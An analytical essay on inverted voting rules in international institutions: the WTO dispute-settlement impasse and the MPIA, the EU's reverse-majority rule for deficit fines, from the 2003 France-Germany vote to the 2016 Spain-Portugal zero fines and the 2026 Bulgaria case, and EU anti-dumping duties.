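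Each adopted ruling also changed the starting point for negotiations. Before the bed linen case, opponents of zeroing would have had to offer concessions in exchange for a ban. Afterwards they had the ban without conceding anything, and the United States would have had to offer concessions to reverse it. American negotiators believed they had already made concessions for zeroing in the Uruguay Round and refused to make more. Canada was by then content with the ruling and saw no reason to give anything up for a clarification. When the United States proposed an amendment in 2007–08 to permit zeroing, the chair of the negotiations suggested allowing it in some circumstances, but a large group of members rejected even that. The wider trade talks collapsed in July 2008 over agriculture.

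In the terms of the agenda-setter model, the ruling had become the fallback, and a single satisfied member could keep it in force indefinitely.

Lamp doesn't think the voting rules explain everything. No member ever formally proposed an authoritative interpretation in response to a ruling, including the United States, which instead spent years trying to persuade the judges to change their minds. In 1999, the United States had also blocked a European attempt to obtain an interpretation on another matter, arguing that the proposal was really an amendment. Members could also agree less formally on what a rule meant before a dispute arose. But when the Appellate Body treated a technical committee's decision as such an agreement, it faced a backlash from members who wanted committee work to stay free of legal consequences.

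Members therefore seem to have had almost no usable way to correct a ruling, though the United States was partly responsible for this. Appointments were the exception, because a single government could block them. That probably explains why a dispute about the content of rulings became a dispute about who would sit on the Appellate Body.

### Appeals by prior agreement

Some members have set up their own appeal process. Article 25 of the Understanding allows disputing states to agree on arbitration, and in March 2020 the EU and 15 other members used it to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body in disputes with each other, and arbitrators hear the appeal instead. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in the dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries. By December 2024 the arrangement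 had 54 participants, counting the 27 EU states. Britain and Malaysia joined in 2025, but the United States has not joined.

An MPIA award binds the two sides because they agreed in advance that it would. It doesn't depend on an inverted vote, and the DSB only receives a copy. Gao points out in *Beyond the MPIA* that this makes an award in one respect more binding than an Appellate Body report, which members could in theory reject.

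Gao nonetheless doubts that a participant's promise under the arrangement would stop it from appealing into the void after a defeat. Gao also argues that an appellant can't lose, because it alone may withdraw the appeal when the arbitrators are about to rule against it. That seems overstated, since most appellants have already lost before the panel, and withdrawing leaves them with the ruling they appealed.

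A more serious limitation is that the MPIA covers only governments willing to join. To put pressure on the others, the EU has given itself the power to retaliate against a state that appeals into the void and refuses arbitration. Gao considers this a plain breach of Article 23's ban on unilateral retaliation.

### The reform talks of 2026

In 2022 ministers set the end of 2024 as the deadline for a fully working dispute system. A first round of talks produced a text of more than 50 pages, but its section on appeals remained unfinished. The deadline passed, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports no movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. At their March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ministers spent a day discussing wider WTO reform without a meaningful outcome.

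The DSB's new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, restarted discussions in June. By September members had agreed that they first needed to relearn the system's history, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). An information session on 27 October covered ways to make panel reports final, which would close the gap in Article 16.4. In the separate, wider reform talks, members now aim for some kind of result at the next ministerial conference in 2028.

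### Appointing judges by majority

The 132 sponsors of the appointments proposal make up about 80% of the membership, easily enough to win an ordinary vote. Under Article IX:1 of the WTO Agreement, members who can't reach consensus decide by a majority of the votes cast unless another rule applies. Another rule does apply to the DSB, so Gao proposes moving the decision to the General Council, where the same governments sit in a different capacity.

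Gao's legal argument relies on Article IV of the WTO Agreement, which lets the Ministerial Conference decide any matter under the trade agreements and has the General Council act for it between sessions. The consensus rule in Article 2.4 of the Understanding mentions only the DSB, so Gao argues that it binds the Council only when the Council sits as the DSB. If the two treaties conflict, the WTO Agreement prevails.

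Opponents reply that Article IV itself requires decisions to follow the specific voting rules of the agreement concerned. Gao answers that the article also refers to the voting rules of the WTO Agreement. This isn't fully convincing, because the consensus rule would protect nobody if governments could avoid it by meeting under another name. The argument from purpose is stronger. The treaty requires a standing Appellate Body and requires members to fill its vacancies, so it would be odd to read one procedural clause as letting a single member abolish it. The question remains open because the Appellate Body, which might have settled it, can't hear appeals.

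Members haven't tried a vote, and the main reason is probably not legal. When Egypt suggested voting in GATT in 1992, Mexico compared the option to an atomic weapon, something to store and never use. WTO members voted by post in 1995 on Ecuador's accession and some waivers, but they have avoided voting since. Gao calls this a phobia and argues that the United States has already used its own nuclear option. But avoiding votes looks fairly rational for any government that values its veto. India, for example, has used the consensus rule to block agreements among smaller groups of members, and outvoting the United States would set a precedent for outvoting India.

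The United States could respond by refusing to recognise the new judges, withholding money or leaving the WTO. Under a more cautious version of the proposal, the General Council would appoint fewer than seven judges. Three could hear appeals, and the empty seats would give members that share some of the American complaints a reason to keep negotiating. Either version would help most in disputes between other states, such as the EU and Indonesia. A state that won a case against the United States would still have to retaliate alone.

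### The ordinary votes behind an inverted one

The negotiators of the 1990s reversed the consensus rule for four decisions and left it unchanged for related ones. Appointments were the most important of these, but the budget was also a weak point. Members could adopt the WTO's budget by a two-thirds majority, but in practice they do so by consensus, and the United States is the largest single contributor. In late 2019 it held up the 2020 budget until the other members accepted limits on spending for the Appellate Body. Reports also can't be adopted by default unless the DSB meets, and in February 2020 a disagreement between the Philippines and Thailand over a cigarette dispute led to the suspension of a session.

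An inverted vote therefore works only if ordinary votes keep staffing and funding the body it relies on. Designers could invert those votes too, for instance by letting a nominee take office unless every member objects, or by keeping judges in their seats until successors arrive. Either rule would have kept the Appellate Body running after 2019. But it would also have left the United States with no lawful way to pressure judges whose rulings it couldn't correct, and a government in that position may well ignore the rulings or leave the organization.

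## The EU's 2011 rule for fining governments over deficits

Countries that use the euro share a currency but set their own budgets, so heavy borrowing by one government can cause trouble for the rest. EU law therefore limits the annual deficit to 3% of GDP and total public debt to 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact, a set of rules from 1997, added deadlines for dealing with governments that exceed these limits.

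The EU enforces its deficit rules in steps. The European Commission recommends each step, and finance ministers meeting in the Council decide whether to take it. The ministers first find that a deficit is excessive and tell the government to correct it. If the government does too little, they can find that it has taken no effective action, then give it formal notice to cut the deficit by a deadline, and finally fine it. Until 2011 every step needed a qualified majority in favour, and the government concerned had no vote on most of them.

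### The vote that failed in 2003

In 2003 the Council found that Germany and France had excessive deficits. That autumn the Commission recommended two further steps against each country: a finding that it had failed to act effectively, and formal notice. Ministers voted on 25 November, and all four recommendations fell short of the required two thirds of the weighted votes.

The two sides were close on the budgets themselves. Both accepted 2005 as the new deadline for getting deficits below 3% of GDP. For 2004, the Commission wanted Germany to cut its underlying deficit by 0.8% of GDP and France by 1%, while most ministers preferred 0.6% and 0.8%. According to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the real obstacle was that Germany would not accept formal notice, the last step before sanctions, however it was worded. Its finance minister was struggling to get unpopular cuts adopted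 at home, and officials in Berlin felt the Commission was punishing them for doing the right thing.

The cable also lists how countries voted. The 11 euro countries voting on the notice to France had 60 weighted votes, so adoption required 40. Spain, Belgium, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece supported the notice, but they had only 30. Ministers then adopted a milder text of their own, which suspended the procedure as long as France kept its promises. Germany, Italy, Greece, Belgium, Portugal, Luxembourg and Ireland backed that text with exactly 40 votes. The votes on Germany split the same way, with France voting in Germany's place.

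Excluding the accused government from the vote had little effect, since France and Germany could each vote for the other. Italy, which expected to be close to the limit in 2004, joined them. The ECB's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned the same day that the decision carried "serious dangers". RFE/RL (2003) reported that even some smaller states on the winning side admitted they might have set a dangerous precedent.

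The Commission sued the Council, and the Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled in *Commission v Council* (Case C-27/04) in 2004. The court annulled the ministers' own text because they had rewritten their earlier recommendations without a new one from the Commission and under the wrong voting rule. But it refused to annul their failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations, because without the required majority there was no decision to annul. The judges added that no provision of EU law set a time limit after which a decision would be implied.

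Ministers therefore couldn't create their own procedure, but they could let the official one stall. Daniel Gros, then director of a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines.

### A fine that needs no vote in favour

After the dispute, governments first loosened the pact by widening the exception for bad economic times, largely at Germany's urging, according to Antpöhler (2012) in *Emergenz der europäischen Wirtschaftsregierung*. The financial crisis followed, and Seng and Biesenbender (2012), in *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis*, count 36 deficit procedures from 1999 onwards, with 23 of the 27 EU members under one at the start of 2012. Ministers had agreed that a deficit was excessive every time the Commission asked them to, but had never imposed a deposit or a fine.

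In 2010, when Greece could not borrow on the markets, the Commission proposed six laws that became known as the Six-Pack. Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, objected that "the fate of a country cannot be left in the hands of experts alone". The Council still approved the package unanimously, and it took effect on 13 December 2011.

*Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) sets out the fines and applies only to euro countries. As adopted, it contains three sanctions, each equal to 0.2% of the previous year's GDP.

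| Sanction | What the Council must find first | What happens to the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest-bearing deposit (Art. 4) | The government ignored a recommendation to return to its medium-term budget path | It comes back with interest once the problem ends |
| Deposit without interest (Art. 5) | The deficit is excessive, and the government has already lodged the first deposit or broken the rules very seriously | It comes back once the deficit is corrected |
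| Fine (Art. 6) | The government has taken no effective action to correct its deficit | It goes to the euro area's rescue fund |

Each sanction replaces the one before it. An interest-bearing deposit becomes a non-interest-bearing deposit and then the fine, with the government paying only any difference caused by a change in GDP. The early warning can apply even to a country with a deficit below 3% of GDP.

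Suppose the Council finds on 1 March that Belgium has taken no effective action. Belgium has until 11 March to ask the Commission, with reasons, for a lower fine or none. The Commission must recommend a fine by 21 March, 20 days after the finding. If it does so on the last day, ministers have 10 days, until 31 March, to reject it by a qualified majority. Otherwise the fine counts as a Council decision, even if the ministers never met. With a GDP of a little over €600 billion, Belgium would owe about €1.2 billion.

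The Commission must make a recommendation, but it can recommend reducing or cancelling the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the government's request. Ministers can also change the amount themselves, but this takes a qualified majority, just as rejecting the fine does.

Under Article 8 of the regulation, however, a government that misreports its deficit or debt statistics, on purpose or through serious negligence, can be fined only if ministers vote for it. That government also has a right to a hearing, and the Court can change the amount. The European Parliament and Council kept the ordinary vote for the offence probably closest to fraud, and reversed it for one that depends much more on economic judgement.

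### The finding that still needs a majority

The Council holds the reverse vote on a fine only after an ordinary vote. Under Article 126(8) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it must first find by qualified majority that the government has taken no effective action. Without this finding, the Commission's 20-day period for recommending a fine does not start. In 2003 the Council failed to make this finding for either France or Germany, so Regulation 1173/2011 would not have brought either country closer to a fine even if it had been in force.

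Governments tried to close this gap in March 2012, when 25 of them signed the Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance, better known as the Fiscal Compact. Under Article 7, euro countries promise to support the Commission's recommendations at every step of a procedure about a breach of the deficit limit, unless a qualified majority of them, not counting the accused government, is opposed. The promise doesn't cover breaches of the debt limit.

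In the Belgian case, the other euro governments would first establish whether enough of them opposed the finding. If not, all of them would have to vote for it, including those that disagreed. The formal vote would still be an ordinary one, but the finding would pass because governments had promised in advance how to vote. Antpöhler notes that the drafters worded the article as an agreement about voting behaviour because the EU treaties set the majority required.

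If the pledge had applied to the 2003 notice to France, the vote would have been very close. Opponents would have needed 40 of the 60 votes, and the states that had failed to support the Commission held only 30. Belgium and Greece held the other ten. Both had voted for the notice and then, once it failed, for the milder text. They could have released Germany and Italy from the pledge by opposing the notice from the start, but that would have meant openly siding against the Commission.

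The pledge is also hard to enforce. A minister who breaks it still casts a valid vote under EU law, and Article 2 of the Compact, quoted by the Austrian Constitutional Court (VfGH 2013), makes the agreement apply only so far as it is compatible with EU law. On Antpöhler's reading, the Compact's special right to sue covers only whether countries have written its balanced-budget rule into national law. Had the pledge existed in 2003, Germany would have had to vote for a notice to France knowing that its own case came next, with little except its reputation to hold it to its word.

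### Who could stop a fine on Belgium

The euro area has had 21 members since Bulgaria joined in January 2026. Only euro countries vote on a fine, and Belgium can't vote on a fine against itself, which leaves 20 voting countries. The 21 members have 356.4 million people, according to Eurostat's figures for 1 January 2024, rounded to the nearest 100,000. Without Belgium's 11.8 million, the voting countries have 344.6 million.

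Rejecting the fine takes 72% of the voting states, with 65% of their population, rather than the usual 55% of states. Article 12 of the regulation sets this threshold by referring to Article 238(3)(b) of the Treaty. With 20 states voting, rejection takes 15 states with at least 224 million people between them. The earlier finding of no effective action follows the 55% rule, so it takes 11 states with the same 224 million.

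| Vote | Votes needed | Smallest groups that can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To find that Belgium took no effective action | 11 states with 224 million people | Any ten states, or three with more than 120.6 million |
| To reject the fine | 15 states with 224 million people | Any six states, or two with more than 120.6 million |

A group in the first row can protect Belgium from the fine, and a group in the second row can make Belgium pay it. France, Italy and Malta could together block the finding. France and Italy alone would meet the population test, but the 55% rule requires a blocking group to have at least one extra member. The 72% rule has no such requirement, so two large states are enough to keep the fine in place. Germany could do this with France, Italy or Spain, and France could do it with Italy. France and Spain would fall about 3.6 million people short and need a third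 country.

A fine would also stand if Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia did not vote to reject it, even if the other 14 voting countries all did. These six small countries have 7.6 million people between them, or 2.2% of the voting countries' total population.

Governments that want to protect Belgium from a fine have their best chance at the finding, when three of them are enough. A month later it would take 15, including at least two of the four largest, and they would have ten days to organise.

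### How much power the Commission gained

Seng and Biesenbender tried to work out how much the new voting rule strengthened the Commission. They place governments on a line from lenient to strict and put the Commission at the strict end. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the Commission makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result depends on the pivotal government, which is the most lenient one whose consent the Commission needs. The stricter this government is, the tougher the measure it will accept.

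When the rule was adopted in 2011, the euro had 17 members and the EU used weighted votes, which it has since replaced. Under the ordinary rule, governments with about 26% of the votes or 38% of the population could block a sanction. The pivotal government was between the second and the ninth most lenient of the 16 with a vote, depending on which countries were lenient. Requiring a qualified majority to block the sanction instead moved the pivotal government to between the eighth and the fifteenth.

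The two researchers placed real governments on the line using an index built from public debt and deficits, interest rates, the future cost of an ageing population, past breaches of the 3% limit and the Commission's view of each country's budget plans. They assumed that governments more likely to face sanctions themselves would be more lenient towards others. On data for 2005 to 2010, inverting the vote moved the pivotal government from Spain to Austria when Greece was the accused, and from Italy to Austria when Spain was. The change did not depend on the crisis, because the pivot in the Greek case also moved on data up to 2008, from Belgium to France.

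The index is a rough guide at best. It puts Greece at the lenient end and Germany near the strict end, but in 2003 Greece voted for the Commission's recommendations and Germany led the opposition. Seng and Biesenbender also conclude that a country's size has no effect on its chance of a sanction. This is hard to reconcile with the events of 2003, when the two accused governments each cast ten votes in the other's defence.

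More importantly, the Commission makes this gain only at the last vote. In the Greek example, it could impose a fine that Austria found acceptable, but it would first have needed Spain to agree that Greece had taken no effective action. Seng and Biesenbender recognise that the Six-Pack reversed the vote only for sanctions, and they treat the planned extension to earlier steps as further evidence of the governments' commitment. The extension turned out to be only a promise, so the Commission gains much less than their model suggests.

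Fines are harder to block today than they were under the old voting weights. Eight large countries could then have rejected a fine on Germany, but now eight countries are never enough. In the Belgian example, if the 20 governments are ranked from most to least lenient, the pivotal one is fifteenth or later.

### Whom the default favours

Seng and Biesenbender expected six governments to protect a sanction: Estonia, Finland, Luxembourg, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. If they still had the same preferences, these six would be just enough to stop the Council from rejecting a fine on Belgium today. They would succeed because of the number of states, since their combined population of 118.2 million is slightly below the population threshold.

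Seikel (2016) objects to this distribution of power, arguing that a change that looked merely technical gave the Commission more discretion when creditor countries already had more power than debtors, and so subordinated economic and social policy to austerity. The EU had made spending cuts easier to enforce but kept the high voting thresholds for laws that restrain markets, such as common social standards. Such a law still needs the support of a large majority of governments, or even all of them, while a fine the Commission proposes for overspending takes effect unless 15 governments object.

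Seikel makes a good argument about the choice of which votes to invert. That choice is political because an inverted vote helps whoever wants the measure. But the Six-Pack as written was less one-sided than in Seikel's account. It also inverted the vote on sanctions for wider economic imbalances, which include large trade surpluses like Germany's as well as deficits. The Commission can also choose to be lenient, as it did with Spain and Portugal in 2016. And the ordinary vote on the finding gives debtor countries some protection if a few large governments side with them.

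### Whether a regulation can invert a Treaty vote

The EU treaties are the Union's highest law, and changing them normally requires every member to ratify. The Six-Pack was only ordinary legislation, so lawyers disagreed from the start about whether it could lawfully reverse the Council's voting rule.

Rödl (2012), in *Kompetenzverstoß der Europäischen Union*, summarises a legal opinion, written with Jürgen Bast, that the EU could not lawfully introduce the inverted voting rule by regulation. The opinion mainly concerns the regulation on economic imbalances, but Rödl expressly extends the argument about voting to the deposits and fines in Regulation 1173/2011. Article 16(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Council to act by qualified majority unless the treaties provide otherwise. The inverted rule requires a qualified majority to block a decision instead of to adopt it, and this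 exception is in a regulation, not a treaty. Rödl adds that only the Council may set its own voting procedures, so Parliament should have had no part in setting this one. Rödl also argues that the Council is formally responsible for the fine but in practice has only a time-limited veto, which shifts power to the Commission in a way the treaties don't allow.

Antpöhler defends the Six-Pack while acknowledging that most German legal opinion was then against it. Article 136 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows special measures to strengthen budgetary discipline in the euro area, and Antpöhler argues that these can include a stricter deficit procedure with sanctions. The regulation also leaves the Treaty's existing fine unchanged, which strengthens the argument. Article 126(11) still allows a fine, by ordinary vote, after a government has ignored formal notice. The 2011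 fine is separate and comes one step earlier, at 0.2%, the same rate as the fixed part of the old fine.

Palmstorfer took up the question again in *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'*, with the subtitle "A Bad Turn for the Union?".

Rödl seems to have the stronger argument about Article 16(3). A power to adopt stricter measures isn't obviously a power to change how the Council votes on them, and a new fine still falls under the general voting rule. The ministers' unanimous approval of the package doesn't help the case for the change, since the Court held in 2004 that the Council could not free itself from the Treaty's procedure. The complaint about the balance of power is weaker for the Article 6 fine, because the Commission punishes a government only after ministers have voted that it failed to act.

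According to Rödl, any member state could bring the question to court by challenging a sanction, even one against another country. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on it, because no euro country has yet had to pay a fine under Article 6.

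## What happened when the EU fine rule was used

On 12 July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action to correct their deficits, a finding ministers had refused to make against Germany and France in 2003. This required the Commission to recommend a fine. It recommended zero for both countries, and neither paid anything.

### Four weeks in the summer of 2016

| | Spain | Portugal |
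| --- | --- | --- |
| Council finds no effective action | 12 July | 12 July |
| Government asks for a fine of zero | 13 July | 18 July |
| GDP in 2015 | €1,081.19 billion | €179.37 billion |
| Fine at 0.2% of GDP | €2,162.38 million | €358.74 million |
| Commission recommends cancelling the fine | 27 July | 27 July |
| Ministers let the recommendation stand | 8 August | 8 August |
| Date of the formal decision | 9 August | 9 August |
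| New deadline for correcting the deficit | 2018 | 2016 |

The ten days for rejecting the recommendations ended on Saturday 6 August, so under EU rules the deadline moved to the next working day, Monday 8 August. That day the Council decided "not to reverse the Commission's proposal", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016).

The official reasons for cancelling the fines are weak. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2016) found that Spain could not plead exceptional economic circumstances, because its economy grew by 3.2% in 2015. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) reached the same conclusion about Portugal, where a mild recovery had begun in spring 2013.

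That left the two governments' requests, and the Commission rejected Spain's main technical arguments. Spain blamed unexpectedly low inflation for its missed targets, but the Commission answered that faster growth had largely made up for it. The Commission also checked Spain's record with a second measure of budget effort, which tends to overstate a country's effort after an inflation shortfall. Even on that measure, Spain had made no cumulative effort from 2013 to 2015, although the Council had asked for 3% of GDP. Portugal argued that a fine would make its deficit harder to correct, and the Council replied that 0.2% of GDP was too small to have that effect.

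Portugal and Spain could still claim credit for earlier reforms and for promises. Portugal had improved its underlying budget balance by more than 6% of GDP between 2010 and 2014, and now promised a further adjustment of 0.25% of GDP in 2017. Spain had reformed its labour market and its banks while unemployment peaked at 26.1%. Its caretaker government offered changes to corporate tax to make up for lost revenue of about 0.5% of GDP, but only a new government and parliament could adopt them.

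Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, was more direct with reporters on 27 July: "Sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public" (DW, *No fines for overspending Spain, Portugal*, 2016). Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier, and Moscovici added that a fine was not the best approach when doubts about Europe were widespread. The Commission could still propose another sanction, suspending some EU structural funds for 2017, but it postponed that proposal until it had talked to the European Parliament.

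### How the rule protected a fine of zero

An inverted vote protects whatever the proposer recommends, even a fine of zero. Rejecting the Commission's recommendation of zero would not have imposed a fine on Spain, because it would have left no decision in place. Ministers who wanted a fine had to amend the recommendation. Under the regulation's 72% threshold, an amendment needed the support of 13 of the 18 other euro governments, representing at least 65% of the 18 countries' population. Any six governments could therefore keep the fine at zero, and could equally have kept it at €2.2 billion if the Commission had recommended that.

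Nobody seems to have tried to amend it. Peter Kazimír, the Slovak minister who chaired the finance ministers at the time, acknowledged that they had no appetite for reversing the Commission, Bion reports in *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*. The public record doesn't settle whether the Commission spared two countries that ministers would have let it fine, or expected a real fine to attract the 13 votes needed to reject it. However, it would have been hard to organise 13 of 18 governments in ten days in August.

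Either way, the Commission now made the political decision. Under the old rule, it could recommend a tough measure and leave ministers to take the blame for refusing, as it did in 2003. Under the inverted rule, a recommended fine will probably stand, so voters in the fined country can reasonably blame the Commission for it. That gives the Commission a new reason for caution. Seng and Biesenbender's model leaves this out because it always places the Commission at the strict end of the range of positions.

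The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises a 2020 staff review, which found that both the Commission and the Council had been reluctant to impose sanctions. The inverted vote had increased the Commission's role, but the Commission had refrained from proposing sanctions.

### Sanctions that ministers voted for

Ministers have imposed fines under the same regulation, but only for misreported statistics, where the ordinary vote applies. In July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because the regional government of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts. Spain challenged the fine, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case in December 2017. In May 2018 the Council fined Austria about €26.8 million over misreported debt in the state of Salzburg.

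These cases were much easier than those of 2016. The misreporting was in the past, the responsible officials were mostly regional, and no government could argue that honest accounting would deepen a recession. The fines were also tiny, and the one Spain escaped in 2016 was 114 times the one it received in 2015. The comparison shows that ministers will vote to fine a member state when the fault is clear and the fine is small. Because the cases differ so much, it doesn't show that ordinary votes produce more sanctions than inverted ones.

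Far more money was at stake in May 2018, when the Commission proposed a regulation to cut EU funds to countries whose rule-of-law failings put the EU budget at risk. Each measure would stand unless a qualified majority of the Council rejected it within a month. At a summit in July 2020, national leaders agreed that the Council would instead adopt measures by qualified majority, and Regulation 2020/2092, passed that December, kept this rule. Hungary and Poland, the most likely targets, had unusual leverage because the EU's seven-year budget was then under negotiation and needed every government's consent.

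In December 2022 ministers used the ordinary vote to suspend about €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary, three months after the Commission had proposed suspending about €7.5 billion. An inverted rule would have set a shorter deadline and weakened the bargaining position of governments that wanted a smaller cut, since the full amount would have stood unless ministers agreed on another. But the ordinary vote was enough to pass a sanction, because the Commission was willing to propose it and Hungary had few allies willing to block it.

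### Smaller fines, with the vote still inverted

The Commission concluded that the fines were too big to use. In November 2022 it proposed lowering them to make the threat more credible, and the EU's 2024 reform of its deficit rules adopted that approach. The reform capped the Treaty's own fine, which applies after a government has ignored formal notice, at 0.05% of GDP every six months. It left the fine in Regulation 1173/2011, which applies at an earlier stage, at 0.2%. In October 2025 the Commission proposed bringing that fine into line.

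The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out the ministers' position for the talks with Parliament.

| | Regulation of 2011 | Council text of December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | 0.2% of GDP, once | Up to 0.02% of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action |
| Cancellation by the Commission | For exceptional circumstances or on request | No provision |
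| Deposits before the fine | Two kinds | None |
| Where the money goes | The euro area's rescue fund | The general EU budget |
| Vote | Stands unless a qualified majority rejects it within 10 days | The same |

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 June 2026. It makes sanctions gradual and less severe but more automatic, according to Bion's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform of European economic*. Member states' ambassadors had the final compromise on their agenda for 24 June, according to the entry for the Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1173/2011 and (EU) No 473/2013* (2026). The 0.02% ceiling evidently survived, because the Commission and the Bulgarian government both cited it in November. The inverted vote almost certainly survived too, since a fine that ministers had to vote for would probably not be described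 as "more automatic".

At the new rate, the maximum fines in 2016 would have been €216 million for Spain and €36 million for Portugal. A government would have to ignore the Council for four and a half years and pay ten fines before they added up to the old single fine.

The lack of a cancellation clause in the Council's text may matter more than the amount of the fine. In 2016 the Commission could recommend a fine of zero because the regulation expressly allowed it. Under the Council's text it must recommend a fine of "up to" 0.02%, which seems to rule out zero but would permit a token sum. Fines for misreported statistics are still decided by an ordinary vote, which the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes as maintaining the current approach.

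The size of the fine was probably not the main obstacle. The Commission was free to recommend a small fine in 2016, but Moscovici ruled out even a symbolic one.

### Bulgaria, the first test of the smaller fine

Bulgaria came under the deficit procedure within seven months of adopting the euro. On 3 June, the Commission recommended opening the procedure because it expected a deficit of 4.1% of GDP for the year (The Sofia Globe, *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria*, 2026). Ministers agreed on 10 July (Bonini, *Bulgaria, il Consiglio UE avvia la procedura per deficit eccessivo*, 2026). The government had until 15 October to present its measures (Money.pl, *Dziura w budżecie pogrąża unijny kraj. Jest decyzja Brukseli*, 2026).

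On 24 November Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, told the European Parliament that neither Bulgaria nor Hungary had done enough. The Commission asked the Council to find that the two countries had taken no effective action, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026). The Commission can formally recommend a fine only after ministers make that finding, and by early December there was no report that they had voted. Many headlines after his statement said the Commission had already proposed a fine, which was premature. Hungary cannot receive this fine in any case, because it doesn't use the euro.

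Commissioner Dombrovskis has nevertheless said that Bulgaria could be fined up to 0.02% of the previous year's GDP every six months, according to *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国* (李, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. *La UE amenaza a Bulgaria con multa de 25 millones de euros* (2026) puts this at about €25 million. The old fine would have been around €250 million. According to the Xinhua dispatch, ministers would have to approve the fine, but if the final law follows the Council's text, it will take effect unless they reject it.

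Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposal unfair (*PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, The Sofia Globe, 2026). He agrees with the Commission that no country has paid before because the old ceiling was so high that it never led to a fine. He considers the proposed fine financially symbolic, but thinks it damages the country's reputation and gives the opposition in Sofia something to use against his government. He also pointed out that the government took office only in May and finished its budget at the end of July.

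The complaint about timing has some merit. Spain had been under the procedure for more than seven years when ministers found that it had taken no effective action, while Bulgaria had been under it for four and a half months when the Commission asked for the same finding. But Bulgaria's deficit outlook had also worsened. The Commission raised its forecast for the 2026 deficit from 4.1% of GDP in June to about 5% in November, and the government itself plans to reduce the deficit only to 4.2% in 2027.

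The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to judge. In June the Commission named five countries, including Germany, with actual or planned deficits above 3% of GDP, but acted only against Bulgaria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*. It also decided that nine countries already under the procedure, including France, Italy and Belgium, had taken effective action so far. There may be good reasons for these decisions. For example, the rules allow extra defence spending, and the Commission assesses countries under the procedure on whether they follow their agreed path. Hungary was also among the nine, although its deficit could reach 7% of GDP in 2026. The Commission preferred to wait until the autumn, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*.

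All of these choices came before any vote under the 2011 regulation's reversed voting rule. If the Commission decides that a country has taken effective action, it sends ministers no recommendation that they could reject. A first fine on one of the euro area's smallest economies would therefore be weak evidence of how the Commission would treat France.

### Whether the threat worked before the fine

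The rule may have worked even though no fines were imposed, since a perfectly effective deterrent would never have to be used. There is some evidence that it had an effect. The number of EU members under a deficit procedure fell from 23 at the start of 2012 to none by mid-2019. Portugal left the procedure in 2017 and Spain in 2019, both having brought their deficits below 3% of GDP by the deadlines set in August 2016.

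The 2016 documents also show that governments made concessions as a sanction approached. In April 2016, a month after a warning from the Commission, Spain's government ordered 12 regions to cut their budgets, though the regions adopted much smaller cuts than expected. Spain promised further measures the day after the Council's finding. Portugal submitted new details of how it would keep part of its budget frozen along with its own request. The threat of a fine, or the chance of having one cancelled, probably led to at least the promises.

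The same documents contain stronger evidence against deterrence. Spain made no cumulative budget effort from 2013 to 2015 and loosened its policy in 2015, although the threat of a fine was in force throughout. Portugal's adjustment stalled after its bailout programme ended in June 2014, which suggests that the lenders' conditions had driven most of the adjustment and that the prospect of a fine was a poor replacement. Countries outside the euro, to which these fines don't apply, also left the procedure during the recovery, including Poland in 2015 and Britain in 2017. Economic growth alone explains much of the general improvement.

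Deterrence also depends on governments expecting the Commission to act. After August 2016, a finance minister who had missed every target could reasonably expect the fine to be set at zero in return for written promises. The threat may have had some effect before then, but it probably had little afterwards.

The Commission has used the inverted vote only to protect a proposed fine of zero, so nobody knows whether ministers would let a positive fine stand, or whether the fined government would pay without first asking the Court to rule on the voting rule. If the Council makes its finding on Bulgaria, that case could provide the first answer within a month.

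## EU import duties, where the inverted vote is routine

Since 2004, the EU has used an inverted vote to decide whether to impose extra duties on certain imports. An anti-dumping duty applies to goods that a company exports for less than it charges at home, and a countervailing duty offsets subsidies from a foreign government. The European Commission proposes both kinds of duty, as it does fines over deficits, but the duties are regularly proposed and take effect.

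### From complaint to duty

Most cases begin when a European industry complains. Crombez and Vangerven (2014), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of the Antidumping Procedure in the European Union*, count 186 anti-dumping cases opened between 2003 and 2013, about 17 a year, including 74 against China. The Commission has to establish that foreign companies are dumping, that this is injuring European producers, and that a duty would not be against the EU's wider interest.

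According to the European Commission's *Anti-dumping Article 5 Investigation* (2018), a timeline for companies, the Commission took up to 45 days to approve a complaint, nine months to impose provisional duties, and another six months to impose definitive ones. The Commission imposes provisional duties itself, so an industry can get some protection before governments vote on the definitive duty. That duty normally lasts five years, and the industry can ask for a review before the duty expires.

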